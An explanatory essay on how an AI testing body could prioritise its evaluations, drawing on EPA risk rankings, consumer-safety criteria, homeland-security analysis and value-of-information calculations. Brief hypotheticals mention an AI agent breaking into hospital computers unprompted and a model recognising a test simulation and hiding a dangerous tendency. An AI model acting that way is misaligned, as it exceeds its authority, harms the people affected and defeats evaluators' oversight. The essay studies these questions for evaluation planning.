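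Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

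These are the estimated effects of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted P-value accounts for how many hypotheses the researchers tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
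| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

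Only one of these results suggests that existential risks distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment, where every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but they can't rule out an effect from years of such coverage.

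The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes, one of the researchers, is more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present problems.

The ratings can't determine how a testing body should divide its staff. Someone can rate their concern about both misinformation and loss of control 9 out of 10, but an evaluator who spends a week on one can't spend that week on the other. The people in the experiments also don't set budgets or hire specialists. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the finding doesn't establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

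Public opinion might still influence budgets, and it may not favour work on catastrophic risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when messages describe harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. But a minister who listens mainly to security officials may still favour catastrophic risks. The British government kept autonomous systems in its institute's remit when it dropped bias, although the timing doesn't show that warnings of catastrophe caused the change.

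To find out whether catastrophe work displaces other tests, a researcher would have to compare budgets and staffing over time, both in evaluator-weeks and as shares of the total. Suppose a government expands its testing body from 100 evaluator-weeks to 150 because it fears losing control of AI, and the time spent on discrimination tests rises from 25 weeks to 30. The share spent on discrimination falls from 25% to 20%, even though those tests get five more weeks than before.

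## What happened when agencies ranked their risks

A researcher could also compare an agency's budget with the sizes of the risks it exists to reduce. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried this in the 1980s. Like an AI testing body, it lacked the resources to do everything and had no common unit for cancer, dying fish and hazy skies.

EPA's laws made it harder to choose between risks. Congress had passed a new one each time a problem alarmed the public, and none had rules for what to do when the money ran out. In 1984, Congress was greatly expanding the hazardous waste programme, and Al Alm, EPA's deputy administrator, had to find room for it in the budget. In EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991), Alm recalls that the agency had no process for such choices, so he made them with little analysis and asked for a study of how to do better. A single office did that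 first study, and managers elsewhere in the agency were wary of it. For the next one, in 1986 and 1987, EPA used about 75 senior managers and experts from all its programmes.

### Four lists of 31 problems

The staff divided EPA's field into 31 problems, such as pesticide residues on food, abandoned waste sites and workers' exposure to chemicals. Over about nine months, four groups each ranked the problems by one type of harm: cancer, other illness, ecological damage, or loss of welfare, which included damaged buildings and poor visibility. They didn't merge the four lists or decide that one type of harm mattered more than another.

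Morgenstern, who directed the study, writes in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987) that the groups did not consider how easy a risk was to reduce, whether people had accepted it voluntarily or shared it fairly, what benefits came from the activity that caused it, or whether the law required EPA to deal with it.

They also ranked only residual risk, the risk that remains after existing safeguards. Minard explains in *A focus on risk* (1991) that, for sewage, an analyst would count the pollution that still leaves treatment plants, not what would reach the rivers if there were no plants. This suited the study, which EPA published as *Unfinished Business*, because its purpose was to find out what EPA still had to do.

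However, residual risk doesn't measure what would happen if an agency stopped its existing work. Suppose one pollutant would cause 1,000 illnesses a year without controls and causes 10 with them, while another has no controls and causes 50. The second ranks higher, but an agency that moved its whole budget from the first to the second would prevent at most 50 illnesses and allow 990 more. Morgenstern accepted that EPA could use the study only to decide where to add effort.

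The cancer group had the best data, and even its ranking relied heavily on judgement. These are some of the entries from its report, an appendix to EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987):

| Problem | Rank for cancer | Estimated cases a year | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | 1 (tied) | About 250 | 4 substances out of more than 20,000 |
| Indoor radon | 1 (tied) | 5,000 to 20,000 | Lung cancers from radon in homes |
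| Pesticide residues on food | 3 | About 6,000 | 200 pesticides, extrapolated from 7 |
| Chemicals in consumer products | 4 (tied) | 100 to 135 | 4 chemicals out of about 10,000 |
| Toxic air pollutants | 6 | About 2,000 | 20 substances |
| Inactive hazardous waste sites | 8 | Just over 1,000 | 6 chemicals, extrapolated from 35 sites to about 25,000 |

By the estimates alone, workers' exposure would rank below waste sites. The group ranked it equal to radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses, because workers might be exposed to thousands of chemicals that nobody had assessed. That was a sensible reason to move it up, but the data couldn't show how far it should move. Morgenstern describes the same problem with toxic air pollutants. About 30 were well understood, and there might be hundreds more. The 30 could account for a small part of the danger, or for most of it if EPA had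 studied the worst ones first.

Some members of the cancer group worried that numbered ranks would look more accurate than they were. According to Leslie Roberts's 1990 report in Science, the staff claimed that the second problem was worse than the thirteenth, but not that it was definitely worse than the third. The group also warned readers not to treat its ranking as a list of priorities for regulation.

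No problem ranked high on all four lists, and none ranked low on all four. Indoor radon ranked high for cancer but low for ecological damage and welfare. Global warming ranked high for ecological damage and welfare but low on both health lists. Depletion of the ozone layer, pesticide residues and the most common air pollutants ranked relatively high on most of the lists. Hazardous waste sites and other threats to groundwater consistently ranked medium or low.

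### Staff rankings and public opinion

EPA's effort didn't match these rankings. Roberts reported that in 1987 the agency spent several billion dollars cleaning up waste and only several million on indoor air pollution and climate change. Morgenstern concluded that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the staff's estimates of risk. In national polls, chemical waste was among people's greatest environmental worries, and indoor air pollution and global warming were among their smallest.

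He didn't think the mismatch was always a mistake. Industrial pollution of rivers, for example, posed a fairly low risk partly because EPA had worked on it for years, and keeping the risk low might take the same effort. That explanation didn't fit waste sites, where the risks seemed low even though EPA had no long history of controlling them.

Later polls give some reasons to distrust public rankings. In polling that the Roper Organization describes in EPA Journal, the share of Americans who considered oil spills a very serious problem rose from 38% in 1988 to 60% in 1990. Between those polls, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Answers also varied with the wording of the question. 51% of respondents called "solid waste created by people's litter and trash" very serious, but only 31% of another group did so when interviewers described it as "non-hazardous waste sites".

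But people could also have good reasons to disagree with the staff. Someone who lives near a leaking waste site didn't choose the risk and may get nothing in return, and the staff had agreed to ignore those features. Better information would not have closed this part of the gap, because it came from the study's design. On global warming, the gap was more a matter of knowledge. Public concern later moved towards the experts' view, and the share of people who called the greenhouse effect very serious rose from 33% to 48% in two years.

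A testing body may find a similar gap between its specialists' rankings and the public's. It could ask people why they rank a harm highly before trying to correct them. If they say that a false facial recognition match is worse because the victim can't avoid the camera, that is a judgment about values, and a cyber specialist has no special authority to reject it.

### The Science Advisory Board's review

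William Reilly became EPA's administrator in 1989 and asked its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, to check the work. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the board's 39-person committee praised the attempt and broadly agreed about which problems were serious, but found fault with the list itself.

The staff had defined the 31 problems to match EPA's laws and departments, so the list mixed overlapping categories: pollutants, such as those in drinking water; sources of pollution, such as mining waste; and the people exposed, such as workers. William Cooper, who led the committee's ecological group, told Roberts that this division "makes no damn scientific sense". The list also left out habitat destruction and species loss, which the committee considered two of the gravest ecological problems.

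The cancer report shows how a problem's rank can depend on how it is defined, even when the danger is the same. The most common air pollutants, which EPA calls criteria pollutants, ranked only 22nd for cancer because the staff had counted cancer-causing particles under toxic air pollutants. They noted that criteria pollutants would move to a higher category if the definition included those particles.

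The committee also complained of missing data, especially on how much of each pollutant people were exposed to. Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide whether a risk to old people is as serious as the same risk to infants, or whether cancer is worse than damage to fertility. The committee thought that such judgements would always influence rankings and that they should do so.

Its own members disagreed about how far to go in ranking risks. The ecological group sorted problems into high, medium and low risk, with climate change, ozone depletion, habitat loss and species extinction at the top and oil spills near the bottom. The health group refused to rank problems and instead named four areas where good evidence supported a high rating: outdoor air, indoor air, drinking water and chemicals at work. Shifrin points out in *Not by Risk Alone* (1992), a note in the *Yale Law Journal*,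 that this really ranked how reliable the evidence was. Pesticide residues on food, third on the staff's cancer list, got only a brief mention because the data were weaker. A testing body that listed only well-documented harms would similarly favour the harms it had already tested most.

The committee made ten recommendations. EPA should direct its effort to the best opportunities for reducing risk, treat ecological risks as seriously as health risks, and improve its data and methods. It should use risk to guide its long-term plans and its budget. It should rely on more than regulation, for example market incentives, and prefer preventing pollution to cleaning it up. It should educate the public, train specialists, find better ways to value natural resources and long-term damage, and press other departments to consider the environment.

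### What changed in budgets, Congress and the states

The 1987 study had changed little inside EPA, although senior staff admired it. Reilly was more determined. He told programme heads to write four-year plans based on reducing risk, and his aides used the committee's draft when they prepared the 1992 budget.

EPA had little freedom to shift its budget. Dan Beardsley of its policy office estimated that laws, salaries, rent and similar commitments fixed 80% of it. Reilly, the administrator, could legally redirect another 15%, but Congress had made its wishes so clear that Beardsley thought you would be "out of your political mind" to try. That left 5%, or roughly $300 million of a total budget of just over $6 billion in 1991.

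Congress's auditors at GAO also traced the mismatch to the law. EPA worked under a dozen or so environmental statutes, often with different standards, so it had little freedom to set priorities across the agency. Baram's *Use of Comparative Risk Methods in Regulatory and Common Law* (1987) found that most statutes let agencies choose which hazards to tackle first within a subject, although some removed even that choice by requiring a review of every new product. EPA could therefore put one air pollutant ahead of another far more easily than it could move money from waste to radon.

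Some spending moved in the direction of the rankings. Roberts reported that Congress was increasing the budgets for climate change and radon while funding for hazardous waste stayed fairly steady. Reilly wrote that the recent strengthening of the Clean Air Act also reflected the committee's priorities. The law is weak evidence of the committee's influence, because President George H. W. Bush had proposed it in 1989, before the committee finished its work. Senator Joseph Lieberman complained that EPA had called for action on lead, a grave risk to children, and then asked for only $4 million to carry it out in 1992.

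Supporters in Congress tried to turn the idea into law. An amendment by Representatives Don Ritter and Dick Zimmer would have made EPA plan its research around at least ten issues connected with the highest risks. A broader bill from Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan would have set up expert committees to compare risks and used their findings to guide EPA's priorities. Neither became law. The EPA report had not compared costs, but according to a note by Louisiana State University's law centre, it later became a "cudgel" for people who wanted to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections.

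EPA also paid states to rank their own risks. Minard, who directed Vermont's project, reports that a committee of 20 citizens spent a year studying the evidence with help from state scientists. The committee ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the state's highest risks, although Vermonters in an informal survey had worried about them least. Unlike most state projects, it also merged its lists for health, ecosystems and quality of life into one, and it openly used judgement to do so. Other projects had looked for a scientific formula and hadn't found one.

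The ranking had little immediate effect on policy. The second phase was supposed to turn the ranking into action, but a new state administration took over before it began and folded it into a review of efficiency and spending. Minard thinks the project would have had more influence if the governor had been involved from the start. Washington State, by contrast, held an environmental summit to build public support and, according to Minard, passed a comprehensive clean air law in response to its ranking. This is only one law, but the difference suggests that a ranking needs someone with power who has agreed in advance to use it.

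### Objections about fairness and prevention

Many environmentalists suspected that ranking was a way to justify doing less. Jonathan Lash, who co-chaired the 1990 committee, told Roberts that "setting priorities was a euphemism for cutting" under President Reagan. Lawrie Mott of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued in EPA Journal that ranking would turn into triage, with a few top problems getting attention and the rest almost none. Mott said EPA should ask for more money if it didn't have enough.

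Minard replied that officials set priorities every day, usually with less information. That is true, but someone also chooses the size of the budget. Staff who publish only a ranked list for the evaluator-weeks they have may make that choice harder to see. It would help if they also listed the useful tests they had to leave out.

Rankings by total harm can also hide who suffers it. The cancer group mostly counted expected cases in the whole population. Applying pesticides ranked tenth, with about 100 cases a year, although the relatively few people who did this work all faced high risks. The group flagged such cases but couldn't estimate how many people faced very high risks in total. Moynihan, who supported ranking, accepted that fairness needed separate attention, because poor people might be more exposed to pollution and Appalachian coal miners would lose more than most from efforts to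 reduce acid rain.

Shifrin also worried that if the executive branch produced the rankings, its budget proposals would seem backed by science, and Congress would find it harder to argue for other values. The same could happen if a testing body's director presented a disputed choice between testing for discrimination and testing for cyber misuse as a technical result.

Bernard Goldstein, who specialised in risk assessment, objected that the method neglected prevention. Analysts can measure the risk from a chemical that people already breathe, but not from one that a company never sold because of a bad early test result. Chemical companies used the Ames test, which checks whether a substance causes mutations in bacteria, to drop dangerous products before anyone was exposed to them. Goldstein considered such prevention EPA's most important contribution, but a ranking of existing risks leaves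 it out. Much of the evaluation of AI models before release is this kind of prevention.

Adam Finkel, another risk specialist, objected to using a single number for each risk. The biochemist Bruce Ames had calculated that a natural poison in a daily portion of peanut butter was 18 times as risky as the residue of the chemical Alar in apple juice. Finkel estimated, with 90% confidence, that the peanut butter was somewhere between 300 times more risky and 30 times less risky. There was about a one-in-three chance that the apple juice was worse. A ranking would put peanut butter first without showing this uncertainty. Finkel still thought agencies should compare risks, as long as they examined what would happen if they got the order wrong.

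### Consumer products and homeland security

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which deals with dangerous household goods, sets priorities without a formal ranking. It has published its criteria in federal regulations, at 16 CFR 1009.8, since the 1970s. Staff consider:

- how often a product injures people and how badly
- how far the product causes the injuries, and how far the Commission could reduce them
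- illnesses and injuries that may appear only later
- the costs and benefits of acting
- whether consumers can foresee the danger
- whether it threatens children, elderly people or disabled people
- how likely people are to be exposed to it.

Staff may add criteria, and the Commission doesn't require full data on each one before it decides. The criteria cover several things that EPA's study left out, including whether action would work and who would be hurt, and they allow for harms that nobody can count yet.

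But the criteria have no weights, and the regulation states that their order does not show their importance. Suppose one toy has choked three small children and a type of ladder has injured 5,000 adults. Under the policy, one commissioner could put the toy first because of vulnerability and unforeseen danger, and another could put the ladder first because of the number of injuries. The criteria therefore work well as a checklist, but an outsider can't use them to tell whether the Commission chose correctly. A testing body that adopted a similar list should at least record which criteria decided each case.

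The Department of Homeland Security wanted something more ambitious, a way to compare terrorism with floods, hurricanes and other disasters. Its analysts described risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences, and often multiplied the three:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × harm if it does.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined this work in *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). Its committee accepted the three components as a reasonable way to think about risk and considered the methods for natural disasters sound because they were based on long records of past events. It thought the department's other methods were not yet good enough to support decisions because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable.

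Multiplication is a particular problem for terrorism because attackers, unlike hurricanes, respond to defences. Suppose there will be one attack, equally likely at either of two railway stations, with an 80% chance of success and 100 deaths if it succeeds. Multiplying the chance of attack, the chance of success and the deaths gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 expected deaths at each station, or 80 in total. Guards then reduce the chance of success at the first station to 20%. If the attackers ignore the guards, the total falls to 10 + 40 = 50. If they respond by always choosing the second station, the total stays at 1 × 0.8 × 100 = 80.

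The committee concluded that no single indicator could meaningfully combine terrorism and natural disasters, and advised the department not to attempt one assessment of everything it did. Instead, it recommended using qualitative comparisons to inform decisions, which leaves the final trade-off to officials. EPA's staff had done something similar by keeping four lists.

AI harms include both accidental errors and attacks by people who adapt to defences. Testing face-matching software for errors doesn't make them more common, so staff can estimate how often they occur from past searches, much as engineers estimate floods. Criminals, however, can switch to another model or method when a developer blocks the first. A testing body that keeps testing only the same abilities may therefore record a falling risk while the attacks move elsewhere.

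### Where AI testing differs

Like EPA's 31 problems, the invented testing body's four harm areas mix different kinds of category. Cyber misuse is something people do, discrimination is an injury to members of a group, misinformation is a kind of content, and loss of control is a way for a system to fail. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers without being told to, the staff could classify the case as cyber misuse or loss of control, and that choice, repeated over similar cases, could change which area ranked first. Before trusting a ranking, the staff could sort the same cases a second way, such as by who gets hurt, and check whether their priorities stay in the same order.

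Low residual risk needs the same caution in AI as it did with rivers. After the British tests of face-matching software, the Home Office bought a better algorithm. If the next test finds hardly any difference between groups, discrimination will look like a small risk, but an update or a careless change of threshold could bring the difference back. A short repeat test would cost far less than the original investigation and would show whether the improvement had lasted. AI safeguards can also disappear in ways that a sewage works can't. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can retrain a copy to ignore its safety training. The residual risk of the developer's own version is then a poor guide to the risk from the copies.

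Some AI testing bodies have more freedom to shift money between risks than EPA had. In 2025 the British government removed bias from its institute's remit by announcement, without legislation. Such an institute could quickly change its budget to follow a ranking, although a minister could overrule the ranking just as quickly. The European Commission's position is closer to EPA's while its testing contracts fix how much money goes to each risk.

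The largest difference between environmental and AI risks is how fast they change. Radon seeps into houses at much the same rate from year to year, so EPA could spend a year on its ranking, and the Science Advisory Board could review it three years later and find most of the same problems near the top. AI developers now replace their leading models within months, and a new model may be able to finish an attack that its predecessor could only begin. A testing body that took nine months to rank harms might produce a ranking based on models that few people still used.

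A faster ranking would be rougher, but EPA's experience suggests that it would lose little of value. EPA's staff trusted only the large gaps between problems, and the board's ecological group was satisfied with three levels. A testing body could sort its harms into high, medium and low in a week or two and write down which results would change each rating. For cyber misuse, the result might be the first time a model completes the 32-step attack in most of its attempts, or succeeds against a network with active defenders. The staff could then revise that one rating when such a result arrived, without waiting for the next full ranking.

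## Why the largest risk may not deserve the next test

Even when ratings of harms are up to date, the harm with the highest rating isn't always the best one to test next, because people may already know enough about it to act. A better guide is the value of information, which is how much a test is expected to improve a decision.

### One test at two levels of risk

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help criminals break into company networks. The model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and the developer releases it without a safeguard, the attacks will cost 100 million euros. A safeguard, such as checking users' identities, costs 10 million euros and prevents the whole loss.

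Without a test, an unprotected release has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20 million, so the developer should pay 10 million for the safeguard. A developer who knew for certain whether the model was dangerous would pay for the safeguard only when necessary, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2 million. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8 million.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose one catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones. For 100 models like this one, the results would be:

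| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | What the developer does | Total cost (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 16 | Protects all 34 | 34 × 10 = 340 |
| Clear | 2 | 64 | Releases all 66 unprotected | 2 × 100 = 200 |

The total is 540 million, or 5.4 million per model. The test is worth 10 − 5.4 = 4.6 million, minus the cost of running it.

Now suppose the probability of danger is 60%. Out of 100 models, the test clears 32 safe ones and 6 dangerous ones, so about 16% of the cleared models are dangerous. Releasing a cleared model unprotected would cost about 16 million on average, more than the safeguard costs. The developer should use the safeguard whatever the test result, so the test is worth nothing, even though the risk is three times as large.

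| Probability of danger | Best choice without a test | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release unprotected | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10% | Either | 9 | 6.3 |
| 20% | Safeguard | 8 | 4.6 |
| 40% | Safeguard | 6 | 1.2 |
| 60% | Safeguard | 4 | 0 |

The test is worth most at 10%, where the developer has no reason to prefer either option. At 60%, a better test could still help, but it would have to catch more than about 94% of dangerous models for a negative result to justify going without the safeguard.

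The same arithmetic gives the marginal value of further work, which is the value added by the next unit of effort. Suppose the test takes 10 evaluator-weeks, and another 10 would raise the share of dangerous models it catches from 90% to 95%. At a 20% risk, the better test is worth 5.5 million. The extra 10 weeks add only 0.9 million of that, compared with an average of 2.75 million per 10 weeks across all 20. Staff should compare the 0.9 million with what the same weeks could add elsewhere.

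### Whether anyone will act on the result

These figures are for a developer that chooses the cheapest option given what it knows. Another developer might release every model unprotected unless someone proves the model dangerous. At a 60% risk, that developer faces an expected loss of 60 million without the test. If it protects only the models that fail the test, its expected cost is 12.2 million, so the test is worth 47.8 million. The largest risk may well deserve the next test if a developer won't protect a model without a failed test.

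If the developer would ignore even an alarming result, the test has no value for this decision. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) proves more generally that an evaluation has no gross value, however large or frequent it is, if repairs cannot depend on its results.

Zhang and Esposito also studied a company whose AI agent interviews job applicants. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks, but the company made only three major changes to the live system in five months. This suggests that the company was limited more by a lack of repairs than by a lack of information, although saving up changes for a few large releases would produce the same pattern. Evaluations also went out of date even when the company changed nothing. After about five weeks, uncertainty about the agent's reliability was as large as the biggest change the team had seen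 after any release. The five-week estimate is rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on a test before they build it, and to have experts agree in advance on the score that counts as dangerous. A testing body could ask the developer or minister what they would do after a good result and after a bad one. If the answers are the same, the test is of doubtful value, and the testing body can learn this without estimating any probabilities.

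### Comparing tests for different harms

The cyber example works because the losses from attacks and the cost of the safeguard are both measured in money. If the loss were 10,000 unfair loan refusals, the staff would need an exchange rate between refusals and euros even to decide whether the safeguard was worth 10 million euros. They would also need one to compare a discrimination test with a cyber test.

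Suppose 10 evaluator-weeks could go to either the cyber test worth 4.6 million euros or a test of loan software that should prevent 300 wrongful refusals. The loan test is better if one refusal is worse than losing about 15,300 euros (4,600,000 ÷ 300). The staff may be able to agree on whether a refusal is worse than that without agreeing on an exact figure. And if the risk of cyber-attacks is 60% and the developer will use the safeguard anyway, they don't need to compare refusals with euros at all, because only the loan test would prevent any harm.

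Value-of-information analysis can therefore rule out some tests, but it can't determine how much discrimination is as bad as a given amount of cybercrime.

### Tests for research, deterrence and public knowledge

Some tests are worth running even if they don't affect a release. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI products, argues that each evaluation should have a clear role in decisions but that not every one has to determine a launch. For example, a test of one debugging task can help developers find and fix a weakness in a coding agent. Research on test methods may also improve decisions about future models.

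A test can be useful as a deterrent even if its results never change what anyone does. Suppose the developer in the 60% example trains its models more carefully because it knows the testing body will check them, and the probability of danger falls to 5%. With the test, the expected cost per model is then 2.85 million euros instead of 10 million. The original calculation did not include this saving, which is 7.15 million euros minus the cost of the extra care.

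Public knowledge is harder to value because nobody can list everyone who might use it. Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported that the public record lacked even the most basic toxicity results for nearly 75% of the chemicals American companies used in the largest volumes. Companies may have had some of those results privately, but workers and customers couldn't use them. A published bias test could help a bank choose software or a rejected applicant challenge a decision.

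The objection is a good reason to count more kinds of benefit, but it is easy to abuse, since almost any test might interest a researcher someday. Staff who defend a test this way should say who would use the result, or who would behave differently knowing the test might be run.

### How chemical regulators chose what to test

Chemical regulators faced this problem decades earlier, with far more substances than laboratories could study. The National Research Council's *Toxicity Testing* (1984), a report by a committee advising a US government testing programme, considered more than 50,000 chemicals. It defined the value of information as how much it reduced the expected cost of misclassifying a chemical.

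The committee's clearest example is cigarette smoke, which caused about 130,000 cancer deaths a year in the United States. One estimate for vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, was about 10 deaths a year. But the smoking figure was probably right to within a factor of three, and another test would hardly change the conclusion that smoking was a grave danger. The committee would rather test a chemical that resembled vinyl chloride and caused mutations in the laboratory, but that nobody had tested in rodents.

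The committee also thought that finding out how many people were exposed to a chemical could be as important as testing whether it was toxic. For AI, a survey of how many hospitals use a system might affect a decision more than another test of the system.

The committee limited its worked example to cancer to avoid comparing the severity of different illnesses. It accepted that the full method might be impossible to apply, because it would require putting many kinds of hazard on one scale. Even for cancer alone, someone had to decide how much worse it was to clear a dangerous chemical than to condemn a safe one.

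Because so many chemicals had never been properly tested, a quick test could be useful even if it made more mistakes than a slow one. Omenn and Lave (1986), in *Cost-effectiveness of short-term tests for carcinogenicity*, argued that laboratory tests without live animals had become accurate enough to screen these chemicals. Their later paper, *Screening Toxic Chemicals* (1988), showed that the best screening test need not be the most accurate or the cheapest.

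The cyber example shows why. At a 20% risk, the developer might choose between three tests, with values and costs in millions of euros:

| Test | Dangerous models caught | Safe models cleared | Value of information | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 70% | 70% | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Middle | 90% | 80% | 4.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Accurate | 99% | 95% | 7.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The low-effort test is wrong too often to be worth running. The accurate test gives the best information, but the extra accuracy isn't quite worth the extra effort.

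### The cost of waiting for a better test

A more recent EPA review draft, *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023), also accounts for delay, since people may continue to be exposed to a chemical while it is being tested. It compared a new five-day animal study, which measures changes in gene activity, with the traditional two-year rodent study across 306 scenarios for chemicals with no existing toxicity data. When regulators weighed health benefits against the cost of controls, the faster process was better in 81% of scenarios, and neither was better in the rest. The traditional process often had a negative net value because its delay and cost outweighed the eventual benefit.

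EPA says the results in the final version, *EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024), show that faster decisions bring significant health and economic benefits. The agency was assessing a product that its own research office had developed, and the scenarios depend on its assumptions about exposure and costs, so the exact percentages deserve less trust than the general point about delay.

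In the cyber example, waiting for a test can also leave the developer worse off than not testing. Suppose the 20%-risk model will be in use for a year, with costs spread evenly over that time. If the developer releases the model unprotected and tests it for six months, it can expect to lose 10 million euros during the test and 2.7 million in the second half of the year. The total of 12.7 million is more than the 10 million it would have paid to protect the model from the start. If it uses the safeguard during the test, the total falls to 7.7 million, so the slow test saves 2.3 million.

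Delay does less damage when testing takes place before release, because the public isn't exposed to the model yet. But a testing body with one week of access may have to choose between a rough answer now and a thorough answer later about a model the developer has already replaced.

### Why a ranked list can choose poor sets of tests

Even if the staff could estimate the value of every test, they might choose poorly by ranking the tests and working down the list until the budget runs out. Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that this procedure fails when the benefits of different projects are uncertain and correlated. It scores each project separately, but the benefit of one project often depends on which others go ahead.

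Overlap is the simplest case. Suppose the testing body has 20 evaluator-weeks for cyber misuse and can choose two of these tests, which take 10 weeks each:

- an attack on a simulated company network, worth 10 million euros on its own
- an attack on a similar network, worth 9 million on its own
- an experiment on whether AI-written emails trick people into giving up passwords, worth 6 million on its own.

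A ranked list selects the two network attacks. But they mostly reveal the same weaknesses, so together they might be worth only 11 million. One network attack and the email experiment would be worth 16 million if their findings didn't overlap.

Tests can also fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two tests for loss of control has a 50% chance of revealing a dangerous tendency. If both use the same kind of simulation, a model that recognises one as a test will recognise the other, and the chance that at least one reveals the tendency may still be only 50%. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, that chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

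Other tests are useful only in combination. To estimate how many people are wrongly identified by police face-matching software, an analyst needs both the false-match rate and the number of searches for people who are not in the database. A list that ranks each test separately could put both measurements near the bottom.

Cox recommends choosing a whole portfolio, as an investor does, instead of ranking its parts. This is right in principle but hard to do exactly, because twenty candidate tests can form more than a million sets, too many to estimate the value of each. Staff could instead ask what each test would add to those already chosen, and treat tests that depend on each other as one project. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) complained that little research had checked whether risk matrices improve decisions. A testing body that adopts a portfolio method should check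 whether it improves its own decisions, since a sophisticated calculation based on guesses may do no better than a matrix.

### What AI evaluations cost

The costs of AI evaluations vary so much that the size of each harm alone would be a poor guide to which tests to buy. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face article, collects prices for automated tests. One project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks by AI agents, or less than $2 per attempt, using nine models and nine benchmarks. Running each evaluation eight times to check whether the agents succeed reliably would bring the total to about $320,000.

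Paying more doesn't always produce a better result. On one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to test succeeded 40% of the time, while another that cost $171 succeeded 42% of the time. Evaluators can run some question-and-answer benchmarks with a hundredth of the original compute and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the largest reported reduction is about 3.5-fold, because each task involves a long series of steps. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking had stayed level or risen, even though the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen sharply.

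Human judgement costs far more than automated evaluation. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a product test with 108 invented conversations. An automated run cost $0.17 and took 12 minutes, while the estimate for human rating was $540 and 27 hours per rater. According to the paper, the automated version is less valid for subtle judgements, so these costs are not for equivalent evaluations.

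Uplift studies, which compare people who have access to AI with people who don't, are larger still. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter statistical threshold for new findings from such studies, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. For a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, that requires about 70% more participants.

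*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had 153 participants and offered 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. Full attendance would total about 23,900 hours. At $20 an hour, the rate in the chatbot comparison, the participants' time alone would cost about $477,000.

Published prices for expert probing are much harder to find, and evaluator-weeks are probably a more useful measure. Four specialists who attack a model for three weeks use 12 of the hypothetical testing body's 100 evaluator-weeks. That may be worthwhile when an automated test has left a decision in doubt.

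### Cheap tests and what they leave out

Even an inexpensive automated benchmark is little help if everyone can predict its result. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models score near the highest level reached so far and their scores are too close to separate reliably. The paper compares the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores with the error expected from a limited number of questions. Scores of 92% and 90% on 400 questions, for example, would be too close. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 no longer reliably separated the leading models. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and keeping the questions private didn't seem to help.

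A buyer choosing between the leading models would learn little from such a benchmark. If every leading model can already write working attack software, testing the next one may not change the decision to use a safeguard, as in the 60% example. But a test that takes little effort can still be worth repeating after an update, even if every model passes it.

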